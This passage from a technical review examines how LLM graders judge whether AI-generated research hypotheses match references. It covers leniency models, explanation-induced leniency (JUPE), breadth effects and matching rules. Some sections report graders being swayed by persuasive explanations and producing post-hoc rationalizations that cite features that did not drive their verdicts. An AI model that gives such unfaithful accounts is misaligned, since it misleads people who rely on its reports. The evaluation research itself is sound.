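It is unclear whether this happened in the chemistry study, because the printed prompt asks only for a score. If GPT-4o returned a bare number, any search for a link took place inside the model, and no written explanation could have influenced the result. The later MAIL study did ask for a reason first, yet MOOSE-Chem's best scores were lower there than in the original study, which is the opposite of what the mechanism predicts. (The two teams graded different sets of hypotheses, so this is weak evidence against it.)

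### An earlier model of leniency

In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues described leniency without any reference to explanations. In their model, a grader judges an answer properly with probability $P_c$. Otherwise it ignores the answer's content and says "correct" with probability $P_+$. This gives

$$\text{true match rate} = P_c + (1 - P_c)\,P_+$$

$$\text{specificity} = P_c + (1 - P_c)(1 - P_+)$$

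where specificity is one minus the false match rate. Adding the two equations gives $1 + P_c$ on the right, so $P_c$ is the true match rate plus the specificity, minus one. For a grader with a true match rate of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, $P_c = 0.55$. Putting that into the first equation gives $P_+ = 0.40/0.45$, or about 0.89. This grader judges properly a little more than half the time, and when it doesn't, it says "correct" in almost nine cases out of ten.

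These are the rates of the lenient grader in the earlier worked example. The stricter grader in that example, with a true match rate of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.855, has a $P_c$ of 0.655 and a $P_+$ of 0.42. In signal detection theory, the two graders are equally good at telling matches from non-matches and differ only in their criterion. In the 2024 model, the stricter grader also judges properly more often. How much of a difference between graders counts as leniency therefore depends on the framework, and we can't tell which framework is right from a pair of error rates.

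The 2024 model is a convenient summary, but it treats lenient verdicts as guesses unrelated to the texts. If graders accept false matches because they find a description that fits both texts, their errors should cluster on pairs where such a description is easy to find. These graders would make few errors when the reference comes from a distant field and many when it comes from the same subfield.

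### Changing only the explanation

Cai and colleagues built the JUPE benchmark (October 2026) to measure how an explanation affects a verdict. Each item has an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 96 wrong and 84 right. It also wrote explanations of 80 to 100 words supporting each answer, right or wrong.

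Fourteen graders rated every answer on four levels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", with and without an explanation. Since the image, question and answer stayed the same, a systematic change in the ratings must come from the explanation. The table gives averages over the 14 graders:

| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in criterion |
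| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 |
| Explanation of a different item | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 |

A plain justification cut the graders' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and a chain of thought cut it by 13.8. The graders also rejected fewer right answers, so they had become more willing to accept both. Their mean discriminability rose by only 0.04 to 0.09, with confidence intervals that include zero. Applying the 2024 model to the average rates gives a similar result. With a plain justification, $P_c$ falls from 0.19 to 0.17, while $P_+$ rises from 0.71 to 0.85.

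Adding explanations to the input lowered the graders' overall accuracy by less than two points, because their extra mistakes on wrong answers were nearly offset by fewer mistakes on right ones. A team that validated its grader by accuracy alone could therefore miss that explanations had made it more lenient.

Even when a grader had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer 36–39% of the time. The explanations did not need to be pushy. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats, and found no correlation between how much rhetoric a technique added and how much less often graders rejected wrong answers. This matters for scientific grading because explanations of how two hypotheses are related are usually sober and would not look like attempts to persuade.

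### What the control explanations rule out

An explanation also makes the input longer and gives it the form of an argument, and either could have caused the shift. The two controls in the last rows of the table test for this. One is an empty explanation, a fixed passage that begins "After carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors" and contains nothing about the item. It made graders slightly stricter. So the form of an explanation is not enough to raise the score, and the text has to support the particular answer.

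The mismatched explanation is a chain of thought for a different item in the same domain. For example, a grader checking an answer about national income might read about the burden of disease in Tajikistan. All 14 graders became stricter with these explanations, and on average they rejected more than half of the right answers. Removing support should have had a smaller effect, so the graders probably treated an irrelevant argument as a sign that something was wrong with the answer. The result confirms that graders respond to the content of an explanation, but it doesn't show how they would grade without one.

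Two graders, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro's criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with every kind of supporting explanation and also with the empty one, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its discriminability rose by 0.50 with a plain justification. But its discriminability also rose by 0.29 with the empty explanation, so the arguments cannot account for all the improvement.

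Luna did not show the same resistance on a separate set of questions about objects in everyday scenes, where the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 75.0% to 70.8% when a plain justification was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell only from 92.5% to 90.8%, while the eight open models' fell by about 20 points on both sets. Stronger graders are generally less susceptible, but a grader that resists explanations on one task may not resist them on another.

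Persuasive explanations can sway graders even when they know the right answer, though less than when they don't. Cai and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions, 93.2% of which the graders could answer correctly. Persuasive explanations still lowered the graders' rejection rate for the wrong answers from 84% to 77%. That drop is a little more than half of the 12.5-point drop on the main set. This part of JUPE most resembles grading with a reference.

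### Instructions that try to undo the effect

Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions to the prompt on ten graders. On average, the graders rejected 40.2% of wrong answers without explanations and 24.4% with persuasive explanations. Asking them to be conservative about accepting an answer raised the 24.4% to 30.4%, and asking them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might bias them, or that it might be persuasive, raised it only to about 25%, and asking for a summary of the explanation had no effect on average.

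The best of these instructions therefore recovered a little over a third of the loss. It seems to have worked by moving the criterion back. Discriminability, computed from the average rates, is about 0.5 without explanations, with them, and with them plus the instruction to be conservative. The instruction also made the graders reject more right answers (14.3%, up from 11.3%).

The averages hide large differences between models. With the conservative instruction, Google's Gemma 3-12B rejected 48.5% of wrong answers, up from 25.8% and more than it rejected without any explanation, but it also rejected 24.8% of right answers, up from 9.8%. The open model InternVL3.5-8B rejected slightly fewer wrong answers with the instruction than without it. Anyone who adds such an instruction to a grading prompt would need to measure its effect on their own grader.

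JUPE shows that a supporting explanation can make a grader more lenient, but its set-up differs from the chemistry study's. Another model wrote the explanations, and the graders received them with the answers. The graders saw no reference, and the explanations argued that an answer was right, not that it matched a reference. A grader has some reason to count an argument it is given as evidence, but writing its own explanation gives it no new information about the texts, so any rise in its score would be harder to justify.

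### Long reasoning chains and strong graders

Generated hypotheses also usually include a rationale that argues for them. We might expect strong graders to check that reasoning and catch mistakes in it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this on factual and mathematical questions. Ten graders judged answers with and without the reasoning that had produced them, again with no reference.

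On 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the small open model Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% correctly. The table shows how often four graders accepted its answers, along with discriminability calculated from the published error rates:

| Grader | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning | $d'$, answer only | $d'$, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 1.02 | 0.65 |
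| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 1.88 | 1.59 |

Once they saw the reasoning, the weak grader accepted almost everything, while the strong graders accepted less. Tu and colleagues conclude that the strong graders sometimes use reasoning chains effectively to improve their judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the correct labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but none of the three strong graders improved in discriminability. (With only 116 correct answers, the small declines in the table could be chance.) The main change was that their criterion became stricter. More than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a grader could raise its agreement just by rejecting more answers, and Claude also went from rejecting about 9% of the correct answers to 44%.

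The strong graders did accept many more wrong answers when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. That model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 46.4% of the same kind of question correctly. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answers, and 87% when it also saw DeepSeek's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

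This result is worse than JUPE's because the graders' discriminability, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, also fell sharply. GPT-4o's $d'$ dropped from about 2.5 to 0.7. A stricter threshold can restore the earlier error rates if an explanation only moves the criterion, but not when discriminability falls this far.

Tu and colleagues also checked whether graders respond to how well a chain reads. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start of the chain, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. A grader that penalises an interruption this heavily probably also rewards uninterrupted chains for reading smoothly.

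### Explanations that follow the verdict

In all these experiments, an explanation changes a verdict. A grader can also reach a verdict for some other reason and then produce an explanation to fit it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) calls this rationalization bias, defined as systematically producing explanations that sound plausible but cite features that did not cause the decision.

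Nobody can directly observe which features caused a decision, so the experiments instead keep the texts fixed, change a label that should be irrelevant, and test whether the verdict or the explanation changes. In most of them, a language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, and five small open models judged which was better. The summaries carried no labels, labels naming a language model or an older method as the source, the same labels swapped, or an uninformative badge that looked credible.

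When the graders first saw swapped labels and then learned the true ones, they changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases, although the two summaries had the same content. The explanations changed even when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report an average shift of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. These figures are hard to accept as averages, because 0.5 on their scale already corresponds to texts with nothing in common. They may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

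If graders rationalize in this way, a convincing explanation is poor evidence that the score rests on a real link. A chemist who reads GPT-4o's account of how a hypothesis relates to the reference and finds it correct has confirmed that the link exists, but not that the link led GPT-4o to give a 4 instead of a 2. Testing this would require removing the linking phrase from the hypothesis and having GPT-4o grade it again.

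Tapwal and colleagues also tried a prompt that told graders to judge accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. This made them more vulnerable to irrelevant style. When one summary contained padding, verdicts shifted toward it by 9 to 14 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 under the ordinary prompt. An assertive tone had similar effects. The criteria probably gave graders more ways to praise superficial features, so they could count padding as "completeness" and an assertive tone as "accuracy". When graders had to settle on their quoted evidence before giving any score, verdicts shifted by two points at most.

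The study does not quite show that reasoning first makes graders worse. The paper describes notes and scores that precede the verdict, but the printed prompt asks for the verdict first and the explanation second, so the graders may never have written out their reasoning before deciding. The experiments also cover only summaries, and the paper reports no confidence intervals for them.

### Should a grader explain before it scores?

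One test in JUPE comes close to the proposed mechanism. Cai and colleagues had six open models reason step by step before rating the answers, with no explanation supplied. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' average rating rose from 55.5 to 61.9 for wrong answers and from 68.5 to 74.6 for right answers. The gap stayed at about 13 points, so the models' own reasoning raised scores without helping them separate right answers from wrong ones.

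When the same models used a numerical scale from 0 to 3, reasoning before scoring had a smaller effect. Wrong answers gained 2.7 points (out of 100) and right answers lost 0.6. Both versions are consistent with the graders' own reasoning leading them to accept wrong answers. But the models had at most 32 billion parameters and the task involved images, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a strong model that compares two hypotheses.

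A finding from December 2025 supports the other side. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models compare answers to 650 questions. Each question had six answers, and the models judged every pair in both orders. A consistent grader should pick the same answer whichever comes first, and its choices should form a ranking without circles such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

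The graders normally wrote a detailed explanation before each verdict. When Feng and colleagues told them to give only the verdict, most became less consistent by both measures. On an easy set, where the six answers came from models of very different ability, nearly all the graders needed the explanation to stay consistent. On a hard set, where one model had written all six answers, Qwen3-30B's inconsistency grew by 52% without an explanation. Some of the strongest graders, such as DeepSeek-V3, were as consistent or more consistent without one on that set.

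However, a grader that accepts every match is perfectly consistent without being strict. Feng and colleagues also used pairwise comparison, where a grader that favours one answer must mark down the other, so leniency toward both cannot show up in the results. Their finding is a good reason to let graders explain themselves when choosing between two outputs, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a grader should explain first when deciding if one output matches a reference.

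In another experiment, they suspected that graders change their standards to suit each pair of answers, so they had each grader write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair. This reduced order-dependent verdicts by 16.1% and violations of a consistent ranking by 11.0%. The result is relevant here because a grader that looks for a description covering both a hypothesis and its reference is also choosing its standard after seeing the texts. Deciding beforehand what would count as a match could probably help it too.

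The results for and against explaining first can both be right, because they concern different kinds of error. Writing an explanation seems to reduce random error, which would also reduce the inflation that comes from selecting the highest scores. But it may also raise the average score of both matches and non-matches. In a study like Yang and colleagues', which selected the top-scoring hypotheses and then compared them with expert ratings, the first effect would narrow the gap between AI and expert scores, and the second would widen it. To measure the effects separately, researchers would need to grade the same hypotheses several times with and without an explanation, against both the right reference and a wrong one.

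## Broad outputs that match many references

Sometimes an output is so broad that it already describes what it and the reference have in common. Suppose a system proposes "using retrieval to make medical chatbots more reliable". That idea is related to dozens of papers, so a grader that compares it with any one of them can correctly report a link. The grader can still overrate the idea, and it would be a mistake to later count the link as a rediscovery. Breadth, meaning how loosely an output is worded and so how many references it could match, therefore makes leniency and relatedness harder to tell apart.

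A match between an idea and a paper is less informative the more other papers the idea would also match. If an idea fits 40 of every 100 papers in its field, a match with one of them provides $-\log_2 0.40$, or about 1.3 bits of information. If it fits only one in 100, the match provides 6.6 bits. A grader given one pair of texts at a time can't distinguish these cases, and most scoring rules give them the same credit.

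### Many comparisons, many chances

A rediscovery benchmark usually compares an output with one reference. Forecasting benchmarks compare each idea with many later papers and give credit if any of them matches. Suppose the grader has a false match rate of $f$ and its errors are independent of one another. The chance of at least one false match in $n$ comparisons is then

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

| False match rate per comparison | 10 candidate papers | 50 candidate papers |
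| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |

A 2% false match rate would look excellent in a validation study of single pairs, but a worthless idea compared with fifty candidates would have a better than even chance of matching at least one.

Assuming independence overstates the chance of a false match. Vague wording that fits one paper tends to fit similar papers too, so false matches cluster on the same ideas. If all ten comparisons for an idea succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one false match would stay at 2% instead of rising to 18%. But benchmarks tend to pick the most similar papers as candidates, and a grader probably makes more false matches among those than among random pairs. $f$ should therefore be measured on the candidates that the grader actually sees.

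### Forecasts of what researchers will study next

In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured breadth directly. Their benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, covers 52 machine-learning topics, such as medical imaging and reinforcement learning, at 12 monthly cut-off dates, for 624 episodes in total. In each episode, a model receives information about a topic's earlier papers and proposes up to five ideas. The references are the topic's papers from roughly the next four months, an average of 313 per episode.

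For each idea, software retrieves the ten papers whose text is most similar. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, then scores each idea–paper pair from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: whether the problem is the same, whether the method is the same, and whether the paper carries out the idea's specific new element (specificity). A pair passes if its problem and method scores add up to at least 5 and its specificity score is at least 2. The hit rate is the share of episodes in which at least one of the five ideas has a passing pair.

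A small difference in interpretation can decide whether a grader accepts a match, as in an earlier run with a different grader (the open model Qwen3.5-9B). The forecast was an automated search, "with tactic planning and turn-level token optimization", for multi-turn jailbreaks, which are conversations that get a model to break its safety rules. Two later papers both scored 3 for problem and 2 for method. The grader accepted the one that equipped its attacker with seven known attacks (specificity 2) and rejected the one whose system discovered its own strategies (specificity 1). The forecast's summary does not say where the tactics come from, but the grader seems to have assumed they were supplied in advance. A different reading would have reversed the two verdicts.

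The best results came from a strategy called Summary, in which the model condenses recent papers into a paragraph of about eight sentences and then forecasts from that paragraph alone. GPT-4.1 had a hit rate of 0.756 with this strategy, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, reached 0.949.

To find out whether the smaller model was vaguer, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate 832 forecasts without seeing later papers, match results or model names. It gave each forecast four scores from 0 to 3, for how specific its problem, method and scope were and how testable it was. The breadth score is 12 minus the total. Under Summary, breadth averaged 3.58 for GPT-4.1's forecasts and 6.58 for Qwen2.5-7B's. Across all 832 forecasts, the match rate rose from 0.205 in the narrowest of four groups to 0.406 in the broadest.

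The same pattern appears within each model. The table gives the breadth score and then the hit rate for four strategies. Direct uses recent abstracts, Retrieval uses abstracts chosen for relevance, and Memory combines recent abstracts with a short digest of older work. (A fifth strategy often produced fewer than five ideas, which makes its hit rate hard to compare.)

| Strategy | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
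| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 1.08 / 0.487 | 3.87 / 0.571 | 3.48 / 0.615 |
| Retrieval | 1.87 / 0.696 | 5.04 / 0.769 | 5.62 / 0.854 |
| Memory | 2.50 / 0.729 | 5.60 / 0.869 | 5.90 / 0.913 |
| Summary | 3.58 / 0.756 | 6.58 / 0.949 | 6.48 / 0.954 |

In all three models, the strategies rank in the same order by breadth as by hit rate. So breadth may explain part of the benchmark's main finding, that summarising the literature improves forecasts, as well as the small model's lead.

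Breadth can't explain all of the matching. GPT-4.1 with Summary and Qwen2.5-14B with Direct are about equally broad, but their hit rates are 0.756 and 0.615. Across single forecasts, the correlation between breadth and matching is only 0.17. The broadest forecasts, with a score of 7.98, came from a forecaster that Li and colleagues trained themselves, and its hit rate was just 0.545. Its descriptions of an approach were typically four words long, and the rubric gives a specificity of 0 to predictions that are only keywords. Breadth seems to help until an idea has so little content that the grader marks it down.

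These results also allow a rough check of the independence assumption. Under Summary, an average of 0.565 of the ten retrieved papers passed for each GPT-4.1 forecast, and 1.470 for each Qwen2.5-7B forecast. Each episode has five forecasts with ten papers each, or 50 comparisons. If these were independent, the hit rates would be about 0.95 for GPT-4.1 and above 0.99 for Qwen2.5-7B. The actual rates were 0.756 and 0.949, which match roughly 24 and 19 independent comparisons. This suggests that accepted pairs cluster, but they include real matches as well as false ones. If false matches cluster to the same degree, a 2% false match rate over 50 comparisons gives about a one-in-three chance of a false hit rather than 64%.

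### Why a stricter gate did not settle the matter

When Li and colleagues raised the required specificity of a match from 2 to 3, Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4.1 shrank only from 0.192 to 0.163. The lead should have disappeared if it came from loose matches.

The specificity score measures how fully a paper carries out a forecast, not how much the forecast committed to, so that result is weaker evidence of better forecasting than it looks. A paper on retrieval for medical chatbots completely carries out the vague proposal at the start of this section. If the forecast had also named the type of retrieval, the patients and the expected failure, the same paper would probably carry out only part of it. A stricter gate can therefore penalise precise forecasts more than vague ones. Under the rubric, the grader should give a 1 when a prediction "is generic enough to loosely fit", but it sees one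 paper at a time and has to guess how many others would fit.

Li and colleagues draw no conclusion about how much of the lead comes from breadth, because there were too few equally broad forecasts from the two model families to compare reliably. To isolate the effect of breadth, they suggest writing a specific and a loose version of the same forecast, checking that both keep the core idea, and grading both against the same papers.

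Human readers did not provide a clear standard either. In an auxiliary study, eight annotators labelled 340 idea–paper pairs from an earlier version of the experiment, with Qwen3.5-9B as the grader. On the 30 pairs labelled by at least two people, Fleiss' kappa was 0.135, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but with agreement this low, swapping one annotator for another could change whether the grader looks lenient or strict.

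The annotators also accepted many pairs that the grader had rejected. They confirmed 45.6% of the grader's matches, but the grader had accepted only an estimated 4.3% of the pairs they considered matches. In an earlier check on this experiment, the grader accepted about 1.7% of candidate pairs. If the same share applies here, the annotators would have accepted around 18%, ten times as many. This is the reverse of the gap in the chemistry study. The annotators may have applied a looser standard, since they had only brief instructions, while the grader had defined levels and worked examples.

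In that earlier check, a single expert labelled 80 pairs, then reconsidered any disagreements after seeing the grader's verdict and reasoning. The expert's final labels confirmed 36 of the grader's 40 matches (90%), about twice the share that the blind annotators confirmed. The two studies differ in other ways too, but showing people the grader's explanation in a validation study risks measuring how persuasive the explanation is.

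### Matching rules set the level of generosity

A grader's instructions determine how broad an output can be and still count as a match. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, July 2026) presents DiscoPER, a system that searches a dataset for patterns without a research question. In one test, DiscoPER searched 800 wildlife observations of eight species and recovered eight of the nine reference patterns, which came from the ecology literature.

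The grader scored each of the system's claims as an exact match (2), a partial match (1) or a miss (0). It was told to count a more general version of a pattern as exact if the underlying mechanism is the same. For example, "Migratory insects shift northward in spring" is an exact match for a pattern about the latitude of monarch butterflies from March to August.

There is a case for this rule, because the monarch is the only insect in that dataset, so both statements rest on the same observations. But they are quite different findings about nature, because the general one covers a large group of species and the system examined only one of them. The threshold for credit is even lower, since a partial match is enough for a pattern to count as discovered, and partial matches include claims that are "too vague". Zhao and colleagues also loosened some of the reference patterns because the observations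 were not specific enough to confirm the originals, which made those patterns easier to match.

DiscoPER also has many chances to match a pattern, because it tests 100 hypotheses per run and 72.7% of them pass its statistical tests. The grader therefore compares about 73 claims with nine patterns. If each claim had a 1% chance of wrongly earning credit for a given pattern, and these errors were independent, a pattern DiscoPER had missed would still count as discovered about half the time. The real rate is unknown. Zhao and colleagues checked the exact matches by hand and agreed with 95% of them, but they did not check the partial matches. The rule does not give credit for everything, since two competing methods recovered only three of the nine patterns under the same grader.

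Worked examples in a grading prompt can be as lenient as its rules. One example in the IdeaForecastBench prompt is a prediction about shrinking the memory that a language model keeps of earlier text, using a trained predictor of importance and mixed-precision storage. It is labeled a match for a paper that uses neither technique, because the prediction and the paper both discard the less important entries. A grader that follows this example will accept a paper that shares the general idea but lacks the details that made the prediction specific.

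*PIA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assessing privacy risks, takes the opposite approach. Its grader is told not to match two items just because both concern privacy or use similar words, and to reject uncertain matches ("When in doubt, do not match"). Under that instruction, the claim about migratory insects might well not have counted as a match. A figure such as "eight of nine rediscovered" therefore means little unless the reader knows the matching rule.

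Even when the grader isn't a language model, someone has to choose how similar two texts must be to count as a match. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared 200 research ideas with 27,589 later papers using a numerical measure of text similarity. The ideas came from two systems, one that searched the literature and one that did not. With a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea matched a paper, which hid most of the difference between the systems. At 0.96, 81% of the ideas from the system that searched the literature had a match, compared with 42% from the other.

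Jiang also found that broad proposals for "holistic frameworks" or "unified approaches" often matched no paper at all. An AI grader had rated one of them, a game-theoretic framework for AI alignment, 8 out of 10 for quality. The lack of matches makes sense because text similarity compares the wording of an idea with that of an abstract, and a general proposal shares little wording with an abstract full of specifics. A language model can reason that the specific work is an instance of the general idea, so it can recognise real matches in different words, but it can also give credit to vague ideas.

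### One-to-one matching

When outputs and references are both lists, a simple safeguard is to let each item match at most once. Suppose an expert lists three requirements for a project and a system predicts two. One prediction, "better training data", loosely fits all three requirements, and the other precisely describes the first. If every match counts, the system gets credit for all three requirements. Under one-to-one matching, the precise prediction is matched to the first requirement and the vague one to one of the others, so the system gets credit for two.

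Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use this rule when they compare an AI grader's reasons for preferring an answer with a human's. They introduced it to stop one broad reason from matching several human ones. They also fix the number of reasons each model may give, so that a model can't gain by listing more. The Matched Score from the chemistry study has no equivalent rule, so one vague phrase could cover two key points.

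The safeguard can work even with a permissive grader. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a study of AI agents that look for security flaws, the grader first links each finding to every known flaw it could plausibly describe. An algorithm then chooses the largest set of links in which no finding or flaw appears twice. IdeaForecastBench instead processes the items in order, which is simpler but can be unfair. A broad idea near the top of the list may be matched to the only paper that fits a precise idea further down.

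One-to-one matching limits how many credits a broad output can receive, but it does not make the first credit harder to get. In IdeaForecastBench, each idea can receive credit for only one paper, and each paper can count toward only one idea. Broader forecasts still scored higher because there were more papers they could match.

### Choosing a stricter grader

*SCIPATHS* (Chamoun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) combines one-to-one matching with a grader chosen by comparison with expert labels. In the SciPaths benchmark, a model receives a published contribution, such as a dataset, and must identify the earlier advances that made it possible. Experts wrote the reference answers for 262 contributions. A common failure is an answer that is too broad, such as "asynchronous reinforcement learning" when the necessary advance was a particular way of handling out-of-date training data.

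Two people labelled 60 pairs of predicted and expert answers, and Chamoun and colleagues compared the labels with the verdicts of two Google models. Only full matches counted. The last three columns follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy:

| Grader | Precision | True match rate | False match rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Flash | 0.652 | 0.977 | 0.30 | 2.5 | −0.74 |
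| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.900 | 0.614 | 0.04 | 2.0 | +0.73 |

Flash accepted nearly every real match and almost a third of the non-matches. Pro made few false matches but missed almost four in ten real ones. In terms of signal detection theory, Pro was no better at telling matches from non-matches, and the small difference in $d'$ could be chance with so few pairs. The graders differed mainly in their criterion, by similar amounts on either side of neutral. (The sample deliberately included borderline cases and disagreements, so the error rates on ordinary pairs are probably lower.)

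Chamoun and colleagues chose Pro because false matches would inflate the scores. GPT-5.4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.152 under Pro and 0.330 under Flash. Since Pro misses many real matches, the lower score probably understates what GPT-5.4 can do.

The lenient grader also rewarded making more guesses. GPT-5 Mini made about nine predictions per contribution, while Gemini Flash, which was also one of the models tested, made about six. Under the strict grader, GPT-5 Mini found 16.1% of the expert answers and Gemini Flash found 24.3%. Under the lenient grader, GPT-5 Mini led by 40.9% to 38.8%.

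The two people who labelled the SciPaths pairs agreed on 90% of them (a kappa of about 0.78). The sample included clear cases, which are easier to agree on. But SciPaths also compares single, carefully defined requirements, while the annotators in Li and colleagues' study compared whole forecasts with abstracts. Narrower units probably make it easier to agree on what counts as a match, and people need to agree on that before they can call a grader lenient.

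### Giving common matches less weight

A scoring rule can also weight matches by how informative they are. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers published in 2026. They split each text into five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Each part gets a weight of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part.

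In machine-learning systems, one of the four fields in the study, 42.6% of papers shared a motivation with another paper but only 4.0% shared an approach. The weights are therefore about 1.2 and 4.6, so a matching approach counts almost four times as much as a matching motivation. Human papers compared with one another scored 13.6% in this field, and a low score for an AI system has to be judged against that baseline rather than against 100%. Averaged over all the fields, the AI proposals reached about 18% of the human baseline.

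Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model but received the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. Vague proposals could explain both results, but so could conventional ones, which many researchers would also think of and few reviewers would admire. The weights cannot separate these explanations because they are assigned to each part of an idea, not to each individual idea. A vague approach that fits fifty papers gets as much credit for a match as a precise one that fits a single paper. To discount vague matches, researchers would have to count how many other papers each idea matches, as a wrong-reference control does.

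## What experts weigh that a matching score leaves out

A hypothesis can match its reference and still be of little use to a scientist. Suppose a chemist wants a stronger gel, and an AI system lists twenty techniques, one of which is the published solution. A grader would be right to report a match, but the chemist may also be right to score the list 2 out of 5, because it doesn't say which technique to try. Yang and colleagues similarly said that their hypotheses might be too unclear to serve as advice.

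### Four things in one score

An expert's score can reflect at least four judgments. The hydrogel hypothesis from the chemistry study illustrates them:

| Judgment | Question | The hydrogel hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correspondence | Does it use the same key ideas as the reference, in a similar way? | Freeze-casting matches directional freezing, and the Hofmeister series arguably points to sulfate |
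| Clarity | Can a reader tell what it proposes? | It names a whole series of ions, so a reader can't tell whether sulfate is part of the proposal |
| Feasibility | Could a laboratory carry it out and test it? | Freeze-casting is a standard method, but the expert called magnesium and lithium a problematic choice |
| Usefulness | Would it change what a chemist does next? | Only if the chemist works through the series and tries sulfate early |

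The Matched Score is meant to measure only correspondence, apart from its deduction for flawed additions. Suppose a chemist's score is half correspondence and half the average of the other three criteria. If a hypothesis deserves 4 for correspondence and 2 for everything else, the chemist gives it a 3 and a grader that applies the Matched Score perfectly gives it a 4, though neither has made a mistake.

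Selecting hypotheses by the grader's score makes this kind of gap more likely, even if the grader makes no random errors. The selected hypotheses have unusually high correspondence, but their clarity and feasibility may be no better than average, which would lower the chemist's score.

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much an AI grader's scores can depend on which quality it is asked to judge. The paper evaluates an AI system, also called IdeaScientist, that writes research proposals for machine-learning problems. One grader, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, scored its proposals and those of rival systems. For relevance, the grader was given the problem and scored how directly the proposal addressed it, "independently of novelty, correctness, and writing quality". A separate prompt covered clarity, actionability, soundness and other qualities. The seven rival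 systems that ran on Qwen3.6-27B averaged about 96 out of 100 for relevance, 86 for clarity, 69 for actionability and 57 for soundness.

On a five-point scale, relevance would be about 1.4 points above actionability and 2 points above soundness. These differences are as large as the gap in the chemistry study, but they come from one grader reading the same proposals. (The comparison is rough, because the two prompts describe their score levels differently, and addressing a problem is easier than matching one particular solution to it.)

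### How clarity affects a score for correspondence

An expert told to score only the match may still mark a hypothesis down for being unclear, and sometimes should. If it's unclear whether the hypothesis includes sulfate, the expert can't be sure that it covers the key point about the salt. A cautious expert withholds credit, while a grader whose prompt allows implicit coverage fills in the missing step.

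Experts also deduct points for reasons that have less to do with the match. If an expert thinks magnesium is a bad choice but can give only one score, the only way to express the objection is to lower that score. A poor general impression can also lower every score an expert gives, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Ideation Arena* (2026), in which experts compare pairs of AI-written proposals, reports correlations above 0.95 between systems' results on its criteria. The study attributes this to a general reasoning ability that helps with all of them, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern.

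Chehbouni and colleagues describe the problem in terms of measurement theory, which social scientists use to examine what a score captures. A measure lacks discriminant validity if it also responds to things it was not meant to measure. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluations of machine-written text, which found vague instructions and inconsistent definitions, so annotators often understood a criterion differently from the researchers who wrote it. AI graders have the same weakness and can, for example, confuse fluency with relevance.

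The chemistry study gives only limited support to the idea that chemists deducted points for unclear writing. The same system wrote the hypotheses in both settings, so if chemists had deducted a fixed amount for its style, the gaps should have been similar. Instead, the gap was almost three times as large in the realistic setting. The explanation could still hold if hypotheses built on the wrong inspirations were also harder to follow or less workable. But in the four cases with printed explanations, the experts mostly objected to the chemistry or to departures from the published study, not to the writing.

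### Scores without a reference

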